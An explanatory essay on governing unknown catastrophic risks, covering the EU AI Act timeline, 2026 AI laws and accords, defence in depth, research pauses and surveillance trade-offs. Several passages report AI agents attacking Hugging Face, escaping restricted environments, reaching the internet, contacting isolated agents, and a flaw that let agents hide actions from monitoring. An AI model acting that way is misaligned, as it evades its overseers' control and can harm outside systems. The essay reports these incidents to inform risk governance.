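The Sendai Framework is the closest thing to a worldwide agreement on every kind of disaster. Its adoption in 2015 widened official work on disaster risk to include human-caused, technological and biological hazards, according to UNDRR's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023). The 2023 UNDRR study interprets this scope as covering existential risk and warns that faster technological change is making it harder for governments to keep up. In that study, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance set out 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology.

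On this interpretation, an unknown hazard would be somebody's concern, but nobody would have to act on it. The Framework is voluntary, has no inspectors and runs only until 2030. The UN's definition of a hazard for this purpose excludes armed conflict, and so nuclear war. Governments also measure their progress partly by deaths and economic losses from past disasters, so a country could meet those targets while a grave new danger was growing.

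A companion report, *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), was more critical, concluding that current systems are poorly equipped for worst cases on a global scale. It reviewed the literature and consulted experts about which hazards could escalate into global catastrophes, and emphasised climate change and AI. One of the lead authors works for UNDRR, so the criticism comes partly from inside the system, but it is still a judgement by specialists who favour more attention to their subject.

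### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than the law, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call the pacing problem. The European Union started writing rules for AI early but still fell behind the technology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
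| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 introduced the two postponements, the National Law Review reported that month. One reason was that technical standards were not ready.

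The 2021 proposal was written specifically for AI, but it sorted systems by their intended use and so had no proper place for general-purpose models, which soon became the most important kind of AI. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for these models during the negotiations.

The same legislative delay matters more for technologies that improve faster. If a law takes L months to write and apply, and a technology's capability doubles every D months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. The AI Act took about 63 months from proposal to enforcement of the general-purpose rules. Over that period, capability would grow about sixfold if it doubled every two years, and about 235-fold if it doubled every eight months, which was AISI's 2025 estimate for AI's cyber capabilities. That trend may not have held for the whole period, so the 235-fold figure is only an illustration.

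Legislating faster would leave lawmakers with less evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI said in its preliminary report of July 2026 that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may lose the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma. Better testing would help, but current tests are often spot checks that cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

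Legislators can reduce the lag by leaving details to officials. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new Act and can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. Officials still need to notice the danger before they can use these powers.

### AI oversight at the end of 2026

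#### Binding laws

The European Union has some of the strongest binding rules on frontier AI. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also search for other risks, including unforeseen ones, a duty that is rare in any field. But the Act excludes military AI, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of testing.

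California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from an AI helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would not qualify because it involves no single incident.

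New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has rules for particular uses of AI, including bans on AI that provides psychotherapy and on discriminatory AI in hiring. Rules for particular uses do not cover dangers that arise in other uses. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, so courts may limit what states can do.

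#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light regulatory approach, and Trump called it "self-policing".

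The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It later became somewhat more specific. On 3 December, officials and companies agreed that each company would hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

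The named areas of concern are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promised to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That promise is broad enough to cover much of what happened in July, but not a new kind of weapon that a model designed at a user's request. At the December meeting, officials also repeated their assessment that recent surprise discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. These discoveries were fairly easy to assign to a named area because cryptography already falls within cybersecurity.

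Existing American law covers unforeseen harm without having to list specific hazards. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, is considering whether liability laws can hold companies accountable. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about 120 days after that date. These laws are binding, but courts mostly apply them after harm has occurred, so they offer little protection against a catastrophe whose damages a company could not pay.

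#### International talks

The UN panel on AI covers much more than the American accord, but it does not cover military uses and can only publish assessments. Yoshua Bengio, one of its chairs, said in July that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. If the panel identified a new danger, it could warn every government at once but could not require any of them to respond.

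On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an international framework with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). So far he has only asked countries to begin discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Call.

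The United States and China have made more progress in talks on AI than in commitments. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official statements differ even on whether to call the subject AI or "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

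Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions only Xi's view that AI should remain under human control. The next day Trump, who had earlier resisted regulation, announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details.

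None of these understandings is a binding treaty. The incident channel might be useful in an unforeseen emergency, because neither official statement limits it to particular kinds of incident. But it only works if a government learns of the incident and is willing to tell its main rival. Even OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### One body or several

The legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed in 2013 that a single treaty should cover catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, with a body of experts to advise on them. The case for a general body is strongest for hazards that nobody has identified, since governments cannot set up a specialised agency for a danger they do not know about. A general body could also compare risks, and might question whether a staff of four is enough for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Global Challenges Foundation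 argues that the main man-made risks are so closely connected that governments cannot address them "in isolated silos".

Specialised bodies are better at enforcement, since an inspector who can measure uranium enrichment would not necessarily know how to audit an AI company. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether one organisation should govern AI. They thought centralisation could save effort and prevent countries from choosing whichever forum suited them, but warned that a central body could be slow to adapt and might have to accept weak rules to attract many members. Both problems would probably be worse for a body that covered every technology.

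A single body would also put all the protection at risk at once. When the United States left the WHO, the IAEA's inspections continued. If one organisation had done both jobs, the withdrawal could have weakened both.

Governments have been reluctant to create even a modest mechanism for responding to global shocks of any kind. In 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, which would bring governments and agencies together during any major global shock. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to such shocks within existing powers. One reason is that a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe receives only part of the benefit. Countries also dislike giving an international body authority over emergencies that they cannot describe in advance.

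The better arrangement is probably a small general body that investigates new dangers and specialised bodies that control them. The response to ozone depletion supports this. When Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, no treaty dealt with the stratosphere, but the UN Environment Programme, then two years old, had a mandate for the environment as a whole. It set up a committee on the ozone layer in 1977 and later hosted the negotiations that produced a specialised treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The process was still slow, and the treaty also depended on the large benefits that the United States expected for itself.

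A similar office for all technologies could be much smaller than the IAEA, but it would need money to investigate warnings, since the analysis of mirror bacteria alone took 38 specialists. It would also need a way to obtain binding decisions, which the UN Charter already provides. The Secretary-General may bring any matter that threatens international peace to the Security Council, and the Council can bind every member state. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision. If either of these two countries saw a new technology as an advantage over the other, the Council would probably be unable to restrict it.

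## Measures that do not require knowing the hazard in advance

Some measures protect against many hazards, so governments and companies can take them before anyone has identified a particular danger. The table compares four kinds.

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | Help against an unrecognised hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones | Research money and delays to some useful technologies | Good if the protection is very general, poor if it has to match the hazard |
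| Defence in depth | Prevention, response and resilience each stop some disasters | Upkeep of staff, stocks and backups that may stand idle for decades | Good for response and resilience, weaker for prevention |
| Slowing or pausing | People gain time to find and fix dangers | Delayed benefits and lost ground to rivals | Good only if people use the time to look for dangers |
| Surveillance and global governance | Authorities stop dangerous acts anywhere in the world | Privacy, national independence and a risk of lasting tyranny | Little until somebody recognises the hazard |

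### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 to mean speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how quickly technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). By 2019 he also stressed who develops a technology and in what context, according to Wen (2024).

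Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology safer. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, for example, prevent unauthorised launches. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm without changing its source. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Low-emission energy is also their main evidence that governments can influence when technologies arrive. It arrived long after fossil fuels, which fits their claim that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread.

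Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea called d/acc in a 2023 essay. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Unchained, the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralised or differential. Buterin worries more than Bostrom about who controls the protection. He objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power", and prefers defences such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, which people can use without trusting a central authority.

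#### Detecting pathogens and designing them

Suppose that tools for designing dangerous pathogens will be widely available in five years and a worldwide detection system in 15, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year in between and negligible afterwards. The ten-year gap adds about 10 percentage points to cumulative risk. Doubling the speed of all research would halve the gap and reduce the added risk to about 5 points. Bringing only the detection system forward by ten years, or delaying only the design tools by ten years, would remove the gap.

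Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose infections double every five days, and doctors would notice the new disease after 100,000 infections. Laboratories that read the genetic material in wastewater might notice it after 1,000, about 33 days earlier. If masks and isolation then lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow 32-fold in the 100 days it might take to prepare a vaccine. They would reach 32,000 with wastewater monitoring and 3.2 million without it. If nobody slowed the spread, infections would have time to double 20 times before the vaccine was ready, and early detection would lose most of its benefit.

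Wastewater monitoring can reveal an unknown virus, because laboratories can look for any genetic sequence that is quickly becoming more common. However, it would probably miss mirror bacteria, because the enzymes used in standard sequencing work on ordinary DNA. Air filters would catch them, because they work regardless of a particle's chemistry. The Future of Humanity Institute recommended investing in early detection and in general-purpose vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics. Filters depend even less on the type of pathogen than these measures do, but they protect only people who are indoors or wearing a mask.

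#### Defensive uses of AI

AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version, so users of the existing release were still exposed.

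The same AI could help an attacker, so it matters who uses it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 90 of them. If defenders use the model first and repair all 90, attackers who later find a random 90 of the original 100 will have only nine usable flaws on average, by Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. If attackers use it first, they will have 90. An AI company can favour defence by giving software developers access before the public, but this advantage disappears if somebody steals the model or a rival releases an equally capable one.

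#### Can anyone predict which technologies protect?

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. For example, a country that felt safe behind a missile shield might be more willing to strike first, and vaccines could help an attacker that had immunised its own side. Some people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change, but Bostrom warned against versions that would let individuals alter the climate. In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help to control others.

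CFCs support Nielsen's objection. They were a substitute for poisonous refrigerants, so an official who followed this principle in 1930 would have had good reason to speed up their development. Nielsen thinks the classification is often fairly clear for existing technologies and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. Even this example is doubtful, because in 2013 governments agreed to phase out HBCD, a flame retardant common in building insulation, after finding that it builds up in living things.

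Sandbrink and colleagues answer that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects. Funders do not need perfect foresight. Choosing correctly 70% of the time reduces risk on average if a good choice reduces risk as much as a bad one increases it. If a bad choice does three times as much harm as a good one prevents, funders need to be right more than 75% of the time. Nielsen recommends repeated evaluations by independent people with different backgrounds. Air filters and protective clothing are among the safer choices because they are hard to turn into weapons and people can stop using them if they cause problems.

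### Several layers of defence

Protective technologies are one part of a wider approach called defence in depth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover if it does. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction is:

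p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that a danger past prevention also gets past response, and e is the chance that a danger past both also gets past resilience. If the layers fail independently and each fails one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand. The chance of a global catastrophe is higher, at one in a hundred, because a catastrophe happens once prevention and response have failed, and resilience only begins to matter after that.

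This result can be badly wrong if the layers share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major war that disables all three layers at once. If each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance that all three fail together rises from 0.1% to about 5%. The formula remains correct, but c, g and e are no longer all 10%. If prevention fails, the chance that response also fails is 53%, because half of prevention failures occur during a war. If both fail, the chance that resilience also fails is 95%.

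Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken defences, even if they could never cause extinction themselves. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had filled the airport with diverted flights, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Emergency plans can have a similar weakness. For example, a plan for a power cut is useless if the only copy is on a computer that needs mains power.

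If AI companies use AI to guard AI, the same flaw could cause both the guard and the system it guards to fail. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. This would let protection improve as the models do, but a monitor with the same training as the agents it watches might have the same blind spots. Human-designed monitoring can fail too. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs.

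#### How to divide the money

Halving the probability that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global, or that it then causes extinction halves the overall probability of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending money where it can halve one of these probabilities the most times. Once a large asteroid hits the Earth, almost nothing can stop the damage from becoming global, so governments would do more good by spending on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. For other dangers, the cheapest improvements in one layer of defence eventually run out, and another layer becomes the better investment. A large enough budget should therefore usually cover all three layers, while a small one might do the most good in a single layer.

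Prevention is hardest when the hazard is unknown, but laboratories can still follow general safety rules, and organisations can make sure that warnings reach decision-makers. If prevention fails completely, two further independent layers of defence that each fail one time in ten still reduce the chance of extinction to one in a hundred. Food stocks and backup communications can help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an unforeseen disaster.

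Resilience also has limits. Self-sufficient shelters could protect people from a disease that travellers carry, but Nick Beckstead has argued that additional shelters would help only slightly, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some protection. A shelter would be much less useful against people or an AI system hunting survivors. Measures can also interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment.

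### Slowing down or pausing

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing viruses might escape and infect people. Scientists observed the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where about 150 participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety grew.

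The moratorium did not require anyone to know how dangerous the experiments were. It was fairly easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on government grants. The feared epidemics never happened, possibly because the danger was small from the start. The episode is therefore better evidence that scientists can pause their research briefly than that the pause prevented a disaster.

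AI developers have much more money at stake. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did. Three years later, companies paused some of their work, mostly after their own models had caused trouble.

#### The pauses of 2026

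| Company | What it paused | What continued | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two-week pause over by 18 August, when the largest run was still on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
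| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | Due to last until January 2027, with a possible extension |

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. The pause covered only models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring.

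The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that test agents found unknown software flaws and ways to escape their restricted environments, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. This is fairly good evidence that a short pause can reveal unrecognised problems if people use it to look for them. However, the pause followed a visible failure, so it does not show that a company would stop without one.

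Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, gives the model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay.

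A six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before, or about 77% more than a full year did.

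#### Proposals for a slower pace

Amodei favours checkpoints in AI development, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer could not advance it further or put it into use until showing that it had specific safety properties. The extra time would go towards improving security, testing and alignment (making AI act as people intend), and studying what happens inside models (interpretability). Amodei does not want development to stop completely. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

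Checkpoints don't require knowing the particular hazard in advance, but someone has to choose what to measure. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they suggest setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can show general progress without a test for each danger. However, two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how they behave or what tools they can use.

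Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei describes Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop the next one as a small first step towards a speed limit. A fixed wait applies even if nobody has seen a warning sign. It might reveal problems that appear within days, but not harm that takes years to develop, as ozone loss did.

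A company that slows down cannot make its rivals do the same, as employees of four leading AI companies acknowledged in their petition. In late September President Trump rejected slowing AI development. He later promised "joint guardrails" with China but gave no details. Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI seemed about to become dangerous. Because such a cut could not depend on voluntary restraint, it would require controls built into chips and international agreement on when to use them.

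#### What restraint costs

Delaying a technology can cause deaths. The World Economic Forum (2016) counts the failure to develop a technology as a risk and gives self-driving cars as an example. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars could prevent half of those deaths, each year's delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths. To save as many of the people alive today, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.007 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but delaying self-driving cars might not reduce the chance of extinction at all.

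Restraint can also delay technologies that protect people. Genetically engineered bacteria were producing human insulin for patients by 1982, and recombinant DNA later became essential to many vaccines. The Asilomar moratorium was short enough to do little harm, but a ten-year one might have delayed both by most of a decade. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. In the model where stagnation is eventually fatal, a long enough halt also removes any chance of reaching a safer level of technology.

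These costs are a stronger argument against broad or permanent restraint than against short, narrow pauses. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty should not prevent protective measures. Critics say it stifles innovation, according to the OECD, while its defenders reply that new technologies need procedures for assessing and controlling risk. The OECD notes that high-level officials tend to use the principle for yes-or-no decisions. The OECD itself puts more emphasis on deciding how and under what conditions to use a technology, as the Asilomar conference did.

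Partial restrictions can be useful even if they eventually fail. Nielsen compares them to locks on a house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still provide some protection. He points out that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, which has allowed the United States to restrict China's access to them. The value of such restrictions depends on how people use the time gained.

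### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers two much more powerful remedies for a vulnerable world. Very effective preventive policing could stop individuals from using an easily made weapon, and strong global governance could stop countries from attacking each other or refusing to cut harmful emissions. Neither can fully replace the other, because a world government that prevented every war might still fail to notice one person making a pathogen at home, and perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from starting wars.

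Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers if somebody seems to be preparing a dangerous act. Bostrom does not recommend introducing the device now, but he argues that something like it might be necessary if a new technology made mass destruction easy.

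A system for identifying people who want to cause mass destruction would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If one person in a million wanted to do so, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. If the system identified 99.9% of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would still miss about eight dangerous people and flag about 830,000 innocent ones. Missing eight might be acceptable if each could destroy only a building, but not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions.

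Surveillance is also little help until somebody recognises the hazard. Cameras in every factory in 1950 would have recorded people making CFCs, but nobody would have known to stop them. Once scientists identified a danger, officials could enforce a ban much sooner with an existing system than if they had to build one first. For this reason Bostrom considers developing the capacity in advance and using it only if it becomes necessary. But a future leader could use it for other purposes.

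#### The risk of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a worldwide totalitarian government could be unusually stable. Past dictatorships often weakened when a leader died or when people could see better lives elsewhere. Surveillance could help a government find dissidents and choose loyal successors, and a world state would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. This is one person's judgement, but permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

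Surveillance could reduce the existential risk from misuse of technology but create another, the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose the hazard rate from misuse is 0.1% a year, and surveillance would remove 90% of it but add a 0.05% annual chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.06% a year. If the hazard rate from misuse were only 0.03%, the same system would raise the total to 0.053%. Nobody has reliable estimates of either risk, so the calculation cannot justify surveillance or rule it out.

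Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help a despot, but thinks it could also make a dangerous world governable. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has considered whether people could design a provably beneficial form, but calls this speculative. Buterin's objection to small groups with opaque power applies here too, since the officials running the system would have the most opportunity to abuse it.

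Narrower monitoring would threaten freedom much less. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen, and inspectors can monitor large data centres without recording anybody's private life. But DNA screening works best with an existing list of sequences to look for. A system that relies less on such a list has to examine more of people's ordinary activity.
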